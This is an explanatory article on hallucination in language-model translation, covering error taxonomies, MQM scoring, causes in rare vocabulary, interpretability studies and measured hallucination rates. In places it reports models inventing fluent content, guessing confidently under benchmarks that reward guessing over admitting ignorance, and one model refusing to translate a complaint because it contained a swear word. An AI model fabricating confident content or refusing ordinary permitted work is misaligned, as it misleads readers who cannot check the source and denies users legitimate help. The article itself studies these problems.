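# Hallucination in language-model translation, and how background information, examples and guidelines change the errors

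## What counts as a hallucinated translation

In machine translation, a hallucination is content in the translation that the source text does not support, whether the system added it or substituted it for what the source says. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, translate fluently between many languages, and this fluency can hide hallucinations. Most people who want a translation cannot read the original, so they judge the translation by how well it reads. Researchers began sorting hallucinated translations into types before these models came into wide use. The types have changed along with the systems, but they still do not cover every case.

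A model writes a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Call the source text x, the translation (the target) y, and everything in the prompt besides the source and the bare request to translate it the context, c. The probability that the model gives to a whole translation is a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x, c) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, c)

Each token yₜ depends on the tokens already written, the source x and the context. The formula has no separate term for faithfulness. A word can get a high probability because the source supports it, or because words like it usually follow the preceding ones.

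In zero-shot translation the prompt carries no example translations, and c is often close to empty. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a typical zero-shot prompt in which they told the model it was a multilingual expert, named the two languages and asked for only the translation. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) gave slightly more context when they had three models translate Galen, a second-century Greek physician. They told each model to act as a classical philologist and preserve technical terms, but named neither the author nor the work. Background information, dictionaries, sample translations and written guidelines would all be part of c.

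### From detached output to detached instructions

The older terms come from neural machine translation, a generation of systems that learned from pairs of translated sentences and could only translate. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes hallucinations that appear when the input is disturbed, for instance by a misspelling, from "natural" ones that appear on clean input. It describes two prominent natural types. An oscillatory hallucination repeats a word or phrase. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) gives an example that consists of the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") repeated over and over. A detached hallucination is fluent but has little or nothing to do with the source.

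*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) split the detached type into strongly and fully detached, and came with a corpus of 3,415 annotated German-to-English translations. When Vasileva and Sim reused part of that corpus, they found the English sentence "The staff were very friendly and helpful" given 104 times as the translation of unrelated German text. They suspected that some of the data was synthetic, but the sentence still illustrates full detachment, because it is correct English that has nothing to do with the source.

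Language models also fail in other ways. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with conventional systems and found that ChatGPT's hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, surplus text and failed attempts to translate. Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation company, describe one such failed attempt, in which a model asked to translate a complaint containing a swear word apologised and offered to help rephrase it.

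Wu and colleagues therefore widened the definition to any output that deviates from the constraints of either the instruction or the source. They divided these outputs into two classes, each with two types. The first class, instruction detachment, covers untranslated text and the wrong language. One model, asked to translate "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah" into Chinese, rewrote it in better English, and another translated a line about small arms into Chinese when the prompt asked for Japanese. The second class, source detachment, covers additions and repetition. The Chinese translation of "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" added that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site that is not in the source. In the repetition example, the output for a sentence about a hotel in the China World Trade Centre ends with a single Chinese character repeated over and over.

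Language models still produce the older types of hallucination with very low-resource languages, which have little training text, translated or not. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports output for these languages ranging from irrelevant text, to text on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, to real translations with invented material added. Dinka and Kanuri were among the worst cases.

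### The missing class

The scheme of Wu and colleagues has no class for substitution errors, in which a fluent but wrong word or claim replaces what the source says. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, a set of guidelines for professional translators who annotate machine output, gives several examples. In one, "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" becomes advice to shake hands. In another, a meeting at 8am becomes a meeting at 8pm. Both translations are in the right language, repeat nothing and are about the right length.

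Some hallucinated translations are harder to notice than others. Someone who knows no Chinese can still see that a line consists of one character, and someone expecting Japanese will soon notice Chinese. An addition is harder to spot, but a bilingual checker can see that the extra words match nothing in the source. A substitution is harder still, because every part of the source has a counterpart in the translation and the checker has to compare their meanings to find the error.

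Wu and colleagues' broad definition would cover a translation that changes the hour, since the output deviates from the source. But they define an addition as a continuation, elaboration or speculation, and a changed hour is none of these. An annotator might still label some substitutions as additions, but there is no separate count of substitutions among the 5,435 hallucinations in their benchmark.

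Later work has begun to address this gap. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala-to-English translation, classifies swapped names and distorted numbers as strongly detached hallucinations. It adds a class of "fluent hallucinations" for antonyms, inverted logic and sentences that swap the participants' roles.

### One sentence, several translations

The table illustrates these boundaries with translations of "LG releases new smartphone", a sentence from Specia's guidelines. Specia gives the "Samsung" version as an example of a critical error and the "new phone" version as an example of a tolerable one. The remaining rows extend the example, and all translations are shown in English.

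| Translation | What changed | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| LG releases new smartphone | Nothing | Faithful translation |
| LG released new phone | Tense, and a vaguer noun | Ordinary mistranslation |
| LG releases smartphone | "New" has gone | Omission |
| Samsung releases new smartphone | A different company | Hallucination (substitution error) |
| LG releases new smartphone in Berlin | A place from nowhere | Hallucination (addition) |
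| The staff were very friendly and helpful | Everything | Detached hallucination |
| The Korean electronics maker LG releases new smartphone | Readers learn who LG is | Legitimate explanation |

Omission is treated separately from hallucination because it invents nothing, but it can do as much harm. For example, Specia's guidelines include a version of the hand-washing sentence that reads only "You will catch the coronavirus".

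Ordinary mistranslation is harder to distinguish from substitution. One rough test is whether the wrong word can be traced to the source. In another of Specia's examples, "Sundar Pichai" becomes "Beautiful Pichai". "Sundar" does mean "beautiful" in Hindi, so the system translated a name it should have left alone. Translating "LG" as "Samsung" fails the test because no reading of "LG" gives "Samsung". The test requires guessing where the error came from, though, and two experts may guess differently when the text is difficult.

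Explanation, which translators call explicitation, is also hard to separate from hallucination because both add words that the source lacks. Vasileva and Sim found that models did it well in Italian: "NSW" became New South Wales, "A&E" became the ordinary Italian term for an emergency department, and "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner". They contrast these with a Dutch translation of a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", where the model replaced "its" with "North Korea's".

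The guess about North Korea may well have been right, but it was still a hallucination because the sentence did not identify the country, whereas "NSW" does identify New South Wales to anyone who knows the abbreviation. If the model had seen an earlier sentence naming North Korea, the same words would have counted as explicitation. Whether a translation is hallucinated can therefore depend on how much of the document is treated as the source.

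Whether a translated statement is true does not determine whether it is a hallucination. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) points out that accuracy in translation means correspondence between source and target, not factual correctness. Specia's guidelines apply the same principle to a source text claiming that it is safe to wander around Mexico City alone late at night. A translation that keeps this doubtful advice intact contains no critical error.

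Vasileva and Sim also tried to find small inventions automatically. They used an aligner, a program that pairs words in the translation with words in the source, and flagged every run of two or more unpaired target words. On 197 English-to-Italian segments, it caught 17 of the 22 inventions that human annotators had marked. It also flagged 59 segments that the annotators had not marked. Only 3 of those 59 were explicitation in the strict sense; the others came from faulty alignment or normal differences between the languages. The five inventions it missed were one word long, such as "breathtaking" added to describe a view of the sea.

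### Marking errors with MQM

Evaluators have long judged translations on adequacy, which is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the source, and fluency, which is how well it reads in the target language. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces these scales to a 1966 report that called them fidelity and intelligibility. Most hallucinations reduce adequacy but not fluency.

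Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) records what went wrong in a translation, which two ratings do not. Annotators mark each error in the text and give it a type and a severity. Of the seven top-level types, accuracy matters most here. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines it as reflecting the source "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", apart from differences that the translation's specifications authorise. Those specifications can allow added explanations, so the note on who LG is might suit a newspaper but not a contract.

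MQM divides accuracy into addition, omission, mistranslation and other subtypes, and makes terminology a separate top-level type. Lommel and colleagues list "MT hallucination" low in the hierarchy, as one kind of mistranslation. Zainaldin and colleagues took the severity levels and some of the error types from MQM for their study of Galen, but declined to make hallucination a category. They assumed that models hallucinate but objected that the label is "impracticably vague". Even an accurate translator of Ancient Greek often has to interpret. Scholars disagree, for example, about which copper compounds Galen meant by *chalkanthos* and *chalchitis*. Zainaldin and colleagues therefore saw no workable test that would separate a hallucination from any other misconstrual. They added that a fluent hallucination is always some specific error of terminology or content, which an annotator can mark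 as such.

For scoring a text this seems right, since a wrong drug name does the same damage however the model arrived at it. But a broad label can hide the errors one wants to count. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) applied standard MQM to translations between English and Arabic dialects. Annotators used mistranslation as a catch-all, and it held 60% of the 6,113 errors they marked. The replacement scheme in *LQM* has a hallucination class, with 190 errors, and an addition class, with 263. Together these make 453, the same number that MQM had counted as additions. They seem to have split the new class off from additions, in which case substitutions were again put in other classes.

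Severity carries most of the weight in the score. Lommel and colleagues define four levels, with these default penalties:

- Neutral (0): a matter of preference, or a fault that is not the translator's.
- Minor (1): limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- Major (5): a serious effect on understanding or use, for instance through a significant change of meaning.
- Critical (25): the error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

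Zainaldin and colleagues add up the penalties, divide by the number of words W so that long and short passages are comparable, and subtract the result from 100:

Score = 100 − 100 × (n_minor + 5 × n_major + 25 × n_critical) / W

An evaluator can also multiply each penalty by a weight for the type of error. A worked example in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a tutorial on MQM scoring, counts one subtype double. The formula for Galen gives all types the same weight.

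In a passage of 215 words, about the length of those from Galen, one critical error deducts 25/215 of 100 points, leaving a score of 88.4. Zainaldin and colleagues set their lower pass mark at 87, so a passage with a dangerously wrong ingredient could still pass. They therefore also reported a stricter rating, under which a single critical error fails the passage whatever its score.

Twenty-five minor errors would also give 88.4. The two passages would have the same score but completely different error profiles (the breakdown of errors by type and severity). A reader could rely on the passage with minor errors even though it was slightly clumsy, while the other would read smoothly but contain one error that might poison someone.

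MQM scores from different studies are often not comparable. Freitag and colleagues, whose version influenced later evaluations of machine translation, dropped the critical level because they thought the distinction between major and critical errors was too subjective for general text. In their scheme the penalty is 5 for a major error and 25 only for a segment too garbled to annotate, so a swapped company name counts no more than a serious grammar mistake. Very short samples are a problem under any version. Lommel and colleagues warn against ordinary MQM scoring of samples below roughly 250 words, because trained linguists disagree about individual errors and a few disagreements can change the score a lot. The Galen passages are slightly shorter than that, but at least two experts marked each one and settled their differences, and the averages cover sixty translations.

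Annotation of this kind is slow and needs people who know both languages, so researchers also use automatic metrics, many of which compare the output with a human reference translation. BLEU counts the sequences of up to four words that the output shares with the reference, and penalises output that is too short. chrF counts shared sequences of characters, so it gives some credit for a correct word in a different grammatical form. COMET is a neural network that takes in the source, the output and usually a reference, and predicts the rating a human would give. According to *CHORUS* (2026), a study of software for professional translators, COMET's training data include MQM annotations. All three metrics return a single number, without identifying the types of error in the output.

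## Why unfamiliar material leads a model to invent

Error marks and scores show what went wrong in a translation, but not why. A model chooses each word based on the source and the words it has already written. When the material is unfamiliar, the words already written can easily influence that choice more than the source does.

### Weak evidence against a strong expectation

Suppose a model is translating an old herbal and reaches the name of an obscure plant. The name appeared only a few times in its training text, perhaps never beside a translation, so it is weak evidence of which plant the writer meant. The sentence so far is much stronger evidence of what usually comes next. After "boil the leaves of", mint or sage appears in ordinary text far more often than the right plant does.

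The model also has to produce a token at every step, and its probabilities for the next token always add up to one, however little of the material appeared in its training data. It could output a note that the name is unfamiliar, but the tokens in that note would have to score higher than the plant names, and ordinary text almost never contains such a note at that point.

Studies of factual questions support the first part of this account. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. It found that models respond to non-existent concepts much as they do to rare ones.

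The arithmetic below is only an illustration, and no network computes its output this way. Give each candidate word a weight:

weight = expectation from the sentence so far × evidence from the source

Let the expectation be 0.30 for a common plant and 0.02 for the correct, rare one.

| Evidence from the source | Common plant | Correct rare plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 3 to 1 for the rare plant | 0.30 | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 |
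| 100 to 1 for the rare plant, thanks to a glossary entry | 0.30 | 0.02 × 100 = 2.00 |

These are relative weights, so one of them can exceed 1. When the evidence favors the rare plant by 3 to 1, the common plant still has 83% of the total weight, and the model writes the wrong name. With the glossary entry, the rare plant has 87%. The two plants have equal weight when the evidence favors the rare one by 15 to 1, because 0.30 is fifteen times 0.02.

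In the middle row, the evidence in the source points to the right plant, but the model chooses the wrong name because that name fits the sentence better. The error therefore doesn't make the translation read badly. Once the model has written "mint", its later choices depend partly on that word, so it may also translate a vague description further on as if it referred to mint.

A glossary strengthens the evidence from the source. Other kinds of context might instead change the model's initial expectation. For example, a model that is told it is translating a work on medicinal plants may start with a probability above 0.02 for the rare name.

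Researchers have tried to measure how much conventional translation systems rely on the source and how much on expectation. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured how much the source and the translation so far each influenced each predicted word. When the system had to continue from the opening of an unrelated sentence, even a very short opening tended to make it hallucinate, and the influence of the source was spread thinly over many words. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word marker into the translation so far. It found that the system largely ignored the source in cases where the BLEU score fell from at least 20 to 3 or less.

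Both experiments altered the translation. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) altered the source instead and found, by contrast, that the source contributed slightly more during hallucinations than during normal translation, by about 0.1. The paper suggests that hallucinations forced by a random opening may differ from those a system produces by itself. It is therefore plausible that some detached hallucinations occur because the model has stopped using the source, but this is a poor general explanation. A substitution error can occur even when the model is using the source, if the evidence there is too weak.

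### The alligator problem

Some translation systems mistranslate the name of one animal as the name of another. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the alligator problem. In one of its examples, a system translated the Meiteilon for "I believe a lion is stronger than a tiger" as "I believe a snake is stronger than a crocodile". In another, a system translated a Twi speaker's wish to be a dog for a day as a wish to be a crocodile.

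Google researchers trained the system behind these errors without human translations. They used text in each language separately, and then translations that the system had generated itself. Words for different animals appear in similar contexts, as do words for colours, months and days of the week. The training text can therefore show that a word names an animal but give little evidence of which one.

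These are also everyday words. The Twi word for "dog" is common among speakers but unfamiliar to a model trained on little Twi. The word's coverage in the training data is what matters, and this can differ greatly from how common the word is in daily life. For Galen's drug names the two match, and rare terms are again associated with failed translations.

Nielsen and colleagues measured the problem in 122 low-resource languages, with 600 to 1,000 segments for each. They listed words for animals, colours, weekdays, months and numbers, and found every English reference translation that contained one. They marked the system's English translation as correct if it had the same word, as a confusion if it had a different word from the same group, and as unknown if it had neither. They did not test translation out of English this way, because a simple text search fails when words change form. For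 example, the Udmurt for April is *oshtolez'* in a dictionary but *oshtoleze* in the phrase "in April 2020".

Across all the languages, the system got 59.4% of these words right and confused 3.8%. In the worst-affected fifth of the languages, it confused 8.3%. The real confusion rate is probably higher, because the animal list has no crocodile, snake or lion, and "dog" translated as "crocodile" would presumably count as unknown. But "unknown" also includes harmless variants such as "a dozen" for "twelve".

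For the repair, a language model edited the system's drafts. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in 2024, and its prompt contained a 4,000-entry lexicon for the language. The results for the worst-affected fifth were:

| Version | Correct | Confusion | Unknown | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system alone | 49.6% | 8.3% | 42.2% | 45.3 |
| Edited without a lexicon | 51.1% | 7.2% | 41.7% | 44.9 |
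| Edited with only the entries found in the sentence | 53.0% | 6.0% | 40.9% | 43.7 |
| Edited with the whole lexicon | 57.0% | 4.8% | 38.2% | 46.3 |

Editing without a lexicon helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the lexicon, as expected from the toy example. In an Udmurt timetable, for instance, the edit corrected "Monday through Friday" to "Monday through Saturday".

Providing the whole lexicon worked better than providing only the entries matched by a text search, probably because the search misses inflected words and synonyms. When editing recovered a correct word, the source contained its dictionary form only 56.1% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, the model must have connected an altered form with its entry or worked out the word from the rest of the sentence.

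The repair did not work everywhere. In Khasi, confusion fell from 12.5% to 4.3%, but in Manx it rose from 13.5% to 15.9%.

Nielsen and colleagues also conclude that language models have the alligator problem when they translate by themselves, but the evidence for this is less convincing. Gemini, translating directly with the lexicon in its prompt, confused 4.1% of the words, but 93% of its results counted as unknown. Its chrF score was still only four points below that of the specialist system. A translation that lost nearly every number, colour and weekday would probably not score so well, so the counting may have been faulty.

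### Failing to start and failing to know

A language model can also fail to translate at all, even if it knows every word of the source. When asked for a translation, it may instead reply to the text as if it were a chat message, expand on its topic, or continue it in the original language.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, looked for the internal cause of these failures in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each layer had 16,384 features.

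The search had three steps:

1. On 98 English-to-Chinese sentence pairs, they looked at the end of the source, the name of the target language and the end of the prompt. They kept any feature that was active at one or more of these places in at least 60% of the samples, which left 1,004.
2. They set each of these features to a high value and recorded how the model's internal state changed.
3. They kept the features that pushed the state in almost exactly the same direction, which left 45.

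They then intervened while the model was translating. Switching off the selected features in layer 25 raised the hallucination rate by 48 percentage points and lowered the COMET score by 8.5. Doubling the activity of a single feature in layer 12 had the opposite effect:

| From English into | Hallucination rate before | After | COMET before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% | 10.4% | 73.6 | 78.0 |
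| Japanese | 30.8% | 17.9% | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| Russian | 29.5% | 16.4% | 54.4 | 55.6 |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 29.5% | 40.5 | 42.0 |

The search for the feature used only Chinese, so the feature is very unlikely to store knowledge of Arabic or Russian vocabulary. It seems to make the model start translating. Amplifying it made the model open more often with a label such as "Translation:", and for Arabic the share of outputs with such a label rose from 46% to 77%. Wu and colleagues argue that the label commits the model to translating. Here again, the words already written influence what the model writes next, but this time they help because the most likely text after "Translation:" is a translation.

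The figures give little information about substitution errors. The study counted output as a hallucination if it was in the wrong language, untranslated, repetitive or unrelated to the source, and it used another language model as the judge. The judge was told to pass a translation that corresponded to the source "even if imperfect", so a lion translated as a crocodile would probably have passed. For Russian and Arabic, COMET rose by less than two points while the hallucination rate fell by 13 points. One likely reason is that many of the outputs that no longer counted as hallucinations were still poor translations.

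Failure to start was also easy to train away. Further training on 20,000 randomly chosen sentence pairs cut the Chinese rate from 19.2% to 3.6%. Training on pairs where the starting features had been least active cut it to 0.9%. Features from the small Gemma also helped choose training data for a larger Gemma, but they gave no advantage with a Llama model from Meta, where ordinary selection methods already cut the rate to 0.3% or less.

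In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) separated the two parts of the task more directly. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They gave models five example translations, corrupted in one of two ways. Some examples were translated into a mixture of languages, which kept the meaning but hid which language to write. Others paired the source with random sentences in the right language, which showed the language but not the meaning. Restoring the activity of one head at a time showed which heads carried the missing information.

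Lasnier and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of a model's attention heads mattered much for translation, about 5 of 1,024 in one Gemma model, and that the heads for language and for meaning were mostly different. When they disabled language heads, 1% of the total, as the model translated out of English, it mixed several languages in one sentence. Disabling the same share of meaning heads often made it repeat the source or translate it badly. Stimulating both groups made the model translate without an instruction about as well as it did with one.

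The signal for "keep the meaning" taken from one language pair generally worked for another, except with poorly covered target languages such as Wolof. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the exception to the small amount of Wolof in the training data. Stimulating the right heads can get a model to translate into Wolof, but it cannot supply Wolof words the model never learned.

Calling any of these components a "switch" is probably too simple. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) also found, in two other models, heads that matter for translation across many language pairs. Disabling the heads that help translation also weakened the models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested, so these heads do more than start a translation.

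### The incentive to guess

None of this explains why later training, which teaches models to be helpful and accurate, does not also teach them to admit when they do not know a word. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers train and score models. Their argument is about question answering.

The first part is about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a classifier: call a statement valid if its probability is above some threshold, and an error otherwise. If valid and false statements look alike to this classifier, the model must also generate false ones. With V as the set of valid statements and E as the set of plausible errors, the result is:

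error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. The ratio |V|/|E| is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

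Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur constantly, so a model learns them well. The same training can therefore produce sentences with correct grammar and spelling but invented content. Hallucinated translations usually take this form.

Word meanings, like birthdays, are partly arbitrary. Nothing about the sound of *oshtolez'* suggests that it means April. But a translator can find clues to a word's meaning in related languages, the parts of the word and the rest of the sentence, and there are no such clues to a person's birthday. The 20% rule therefore gives no usable estimate for vocabulary, although the underlying reason for the errors still applies.

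The second part is about scoring. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

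Human preferences may also encourage models to invent. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings help train models often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and language models used as judges make this worse.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested the scoring argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, giving 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of the time. In one condition, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so the model would look worse in a ranking by accuracy. With one point off for each error, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern. When the question stated a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below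 zero without the double check, which is worse than abstaining every time.

### When a blank is also an error

Admitting ignorance seems at first even harder to justify in translation than in question answering. "I don't know" is a complete reply to a question, but a translation that leaves out the plant is incomplete. MQM counts the gap as an omission, and BLEU and chrF give no credit for it. Wu and colleagues go further and count a refusal to translate as a hallucination.

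Severity levels can reverse the incentive to guess. Suppose an annotator would mark a missing drug name as major, at 5 points, and a wrong one as critical, at 25. A guess that is right with probability p loses 25 × (1 − p) points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a gap only if p is above 0.8. Under a scheme with no critical level, where both errors lose 5 points, guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. MQM can therefore include the kind of threshold that Kalai and colleagues want, but only when annotators treat a wrong word as worse than a missing one.

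Even a good threshold depends on the model's confidence being accurate. In the toy example the common plant had 83% of the weight, so a model that was allowed to leave a gap would still have written the wrong name. That confidence might be justified across ordinary texts, where the common plant is usually the right one, but it would be wrong far more often in a herbal full of rare plants. Confidence based on everyday text is least reliable in specialist texts, where readers most need it to be accurate.

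OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Abstaining from a whole translation avoids hallucinations but leaves the reader with no translation. A human translator who doesn't recognise a plant's name can instead keep the original word, write "a plant" or mark the name as doubtful. These options resemble answering "sometime in autumn" to a question about a birthday, which Kalai and colleagues contrast with giving a confident but invented date. Whether a model gets credit for them depends on the evaluation. The judge in *Finding the Translation Switch*, for example, had instructions to accept names and technical terms left in the original language, but not other untranslated words.

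Substitution errors cannot originate in the incentive to guess. The specialist system confused lions with snakes even though it was not a chatbot trained to please people or to do well on question-and-answer benchmarks. Weak evidence and a strong expectation are enough to produce the error. Scoring that rewards guessing helps explain why the error persists in models that could have learned to express doubt.

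It is still unclear how much better a translation system would do if it learned when to abstain. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed rules to recover from failures. The paper identifies a learned abstention policy as the natural comparison but does not train or test one.

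## How often models invent content, and in which texts

In published studies, invented content is generally rare in everyday sentences between widely used languages and much more common where the words or the language are rare. This fits the view that invention comes from weak evidence in the source. The published rates range from 0.01% to 84%, but much of this spread comes from how researchers picked the sentences and what they counted as a hallucination.

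### Two rates from one benchmark

Wu and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in about 0.03% of translations, or one in 3,000, when they built HalloMTBench, a benchmark released in 2025. For each of 11 target languages, they drew 370,000 English sentences from public collections, about 4 million in total. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated all of them, producing about 16 million translations. Three language models then judged every translation, and five professional linguists reviewed those that at least two of the judges had flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, which make up the benchmark.

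Wu and colleagues had 17 models translate the source texts of those 5,435 translations. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were slightly higher. The other models were all below 58%, except Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, at 84%.

Every sentence in this second test had already made at least one of the four original models hallucinate, so the 33% is a rate on known failures. If a model hallucinated on a third of these 5,435 sentences, about 1,800, and on nothing else in the pool of 4 million, its rate over the whole pool would be 0.04%.

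A trade-press article, Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, reported hallucination rates of 33% to nearly 60% and said that even top models hallucinate frequently when they translate. It mentions that the benchmark is a stress test, but not that a model had already failed on every sentence in it. A reader would naturally conclude that at least a third of ordinary translations contain invented content. Wu and colleagues made this mistake easy by heading the figures "Overall Hallucination Rates" and calling the problem "a pervasive issue".

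The ranking of the 17 models is doubtful too. The four original models were at a disadvantage, since the test sentences were chosen partly because those models had failed on them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, were also two of the three judges, and may have missed the kinds of error they make themselves.

The 0.03% isn't a general rate either, because all 11 target languages have plenty of training text and the judges checked only for the benchmark's four types of hallucination. Those types exclude substitution errors, so the judges would probably not have flagged the meeting that moved from 8am to 8pm. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of hallucination. But they measured this on the 5,435 confirmed cases, which the judges had already flagged, so it doesn't measure how many hallucinations the judges missed.

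Some of the confirmed cases may also be false alarms. The benchmark counts the line about small arms as Chinese output where the prompt asked for Japanese, but the line is also correct Japanese, because both languages write those words and dates with the same characters. It is hard to know how many such cases there are, but wrong-language output made up about two thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, usually Chinese for Japanese or Spanish for Portuguese. In both pairs, a short line can be correct in either language.

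In the benchmark, the hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. Wu and colleagues suggest that very short texts give a model too little context. That seems plausible, but the language of the output is also harder to identify when the text is very short, which complicates the finding.

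### Ordinary news

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, measured a rate on sentences that nobody had selected for difficulty. They had ALMA-7B-R, a small translation model built on Meta's Llama 2, translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector compared the meaning of each translation with its source and gave it a hallucination score, which was higher the less the two had in common. They counted every translation that scored at least 0.5, and later repeated the count with lower thresholds:

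| From English into | Score of 0.5 or more | 0.45 or more | 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39 | 59 | 199 |
| Czech | 179 | 380 | 1,388 |
| Russian | 196 | 297 | 765 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 1,271 | 4,873 |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 6,024 | 17,994 |
| Average rate | 0.13% | 0.34% | 1.07% |

At the strictest threshold, the rates ranged from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese. A small change in the threshold made the average eight times higher. The strict setting is well justified, because native speakers who checked a separate batch of flagged translations found severe errors in 97% of the Chinese ones and 87% of the German ones. Looser settings probably flag more ordinary mistranslations. But the check covered only flagged translations, so the 0.13% average is best read as the rate of the worst failures, in which hardly any of the source's meaning survives. A translated news report with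 one wrong company name would score as a close match and not be flagged.

Chinese was the worst of the five languages here, but in HalloMTBench it was the best of 11, with 51 confirmed cases against 1,025 for Portuguese. The failures counted in the two studies were largely different: about 86% of ALMA's Chinese hallucinations contained repeated phrases, whereas HalloMTBench had a lot of output in the wrong language. The risk of hallucination in a target language therefore depends a lot on the model, and a warning about English-to-Chinese translation from one study may not apply to another system.

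Tang and colleagues also looked for features of the source text that trigger hallucinations. Hallucinations were associated with quotation marks in Chinese, Czech and Russian, with web addresses in Chinese, and with words in capitals in Czech and Russian. They found no significant association for German or Icelandic, although there were too few cases in German to conclude much.

Some sentences seem more likely than others to fail across languages, although the researchers concluded that there was no strong tendency of this kind because the lists of failures hardly overlapped. For example, 202 sentences failed in Czech and 2,178 in Chinese, but only 17 failed in both. That overlap is small, but if failures in the two languages were independent, we would expect only about one sentence to fail in both.

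Further training on pairs of hallucinated and corrected translations cut the average rate from 0.13% to 0.005%. Developers can therefore remove most of the severe failures in well-covered languages, as they can with a model's failure to start translating. Researchers need better data to measure subtler failures. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) released 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the exact hallucinated words. Researchers can use these samples to test how many hallucinations a detector misses.

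### Languages with little training text

Much higher rates come from low-resource languages. The best-known figures are from 2023, when Guerreiro and colleagues tested M2M-100, a family of conventional translation systems in three sizes. They paired 32 languages with English, in both directions, and grouped the language pairs by how much training text was available:

| Training text available | Smallest system | Middle | Largest |
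|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 15.2% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| A moderate amount | 0.25% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| A lot | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |

A few language pairs with very high rates raise the averages in the top row. The median low-resource pair had a rate between 1.4% and 2.9%, depending on the system. In a separate test of translation between non-English languages, the mid-sized system hallucinated in nearly half its translations for some pairs with little or no training data, such as Afrikaans to Zulu. The smallest system hallucinated more often when translating out of English (6.2% of translations) than into English (1.8%).

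Medical content did not raise hallucination rates. On texts about COVID-19 in low-resource languages, the largest system hallucinated 0.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% on Wikipedia text in the same languages. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the systems' training data included enough varied web text to cover medicine.

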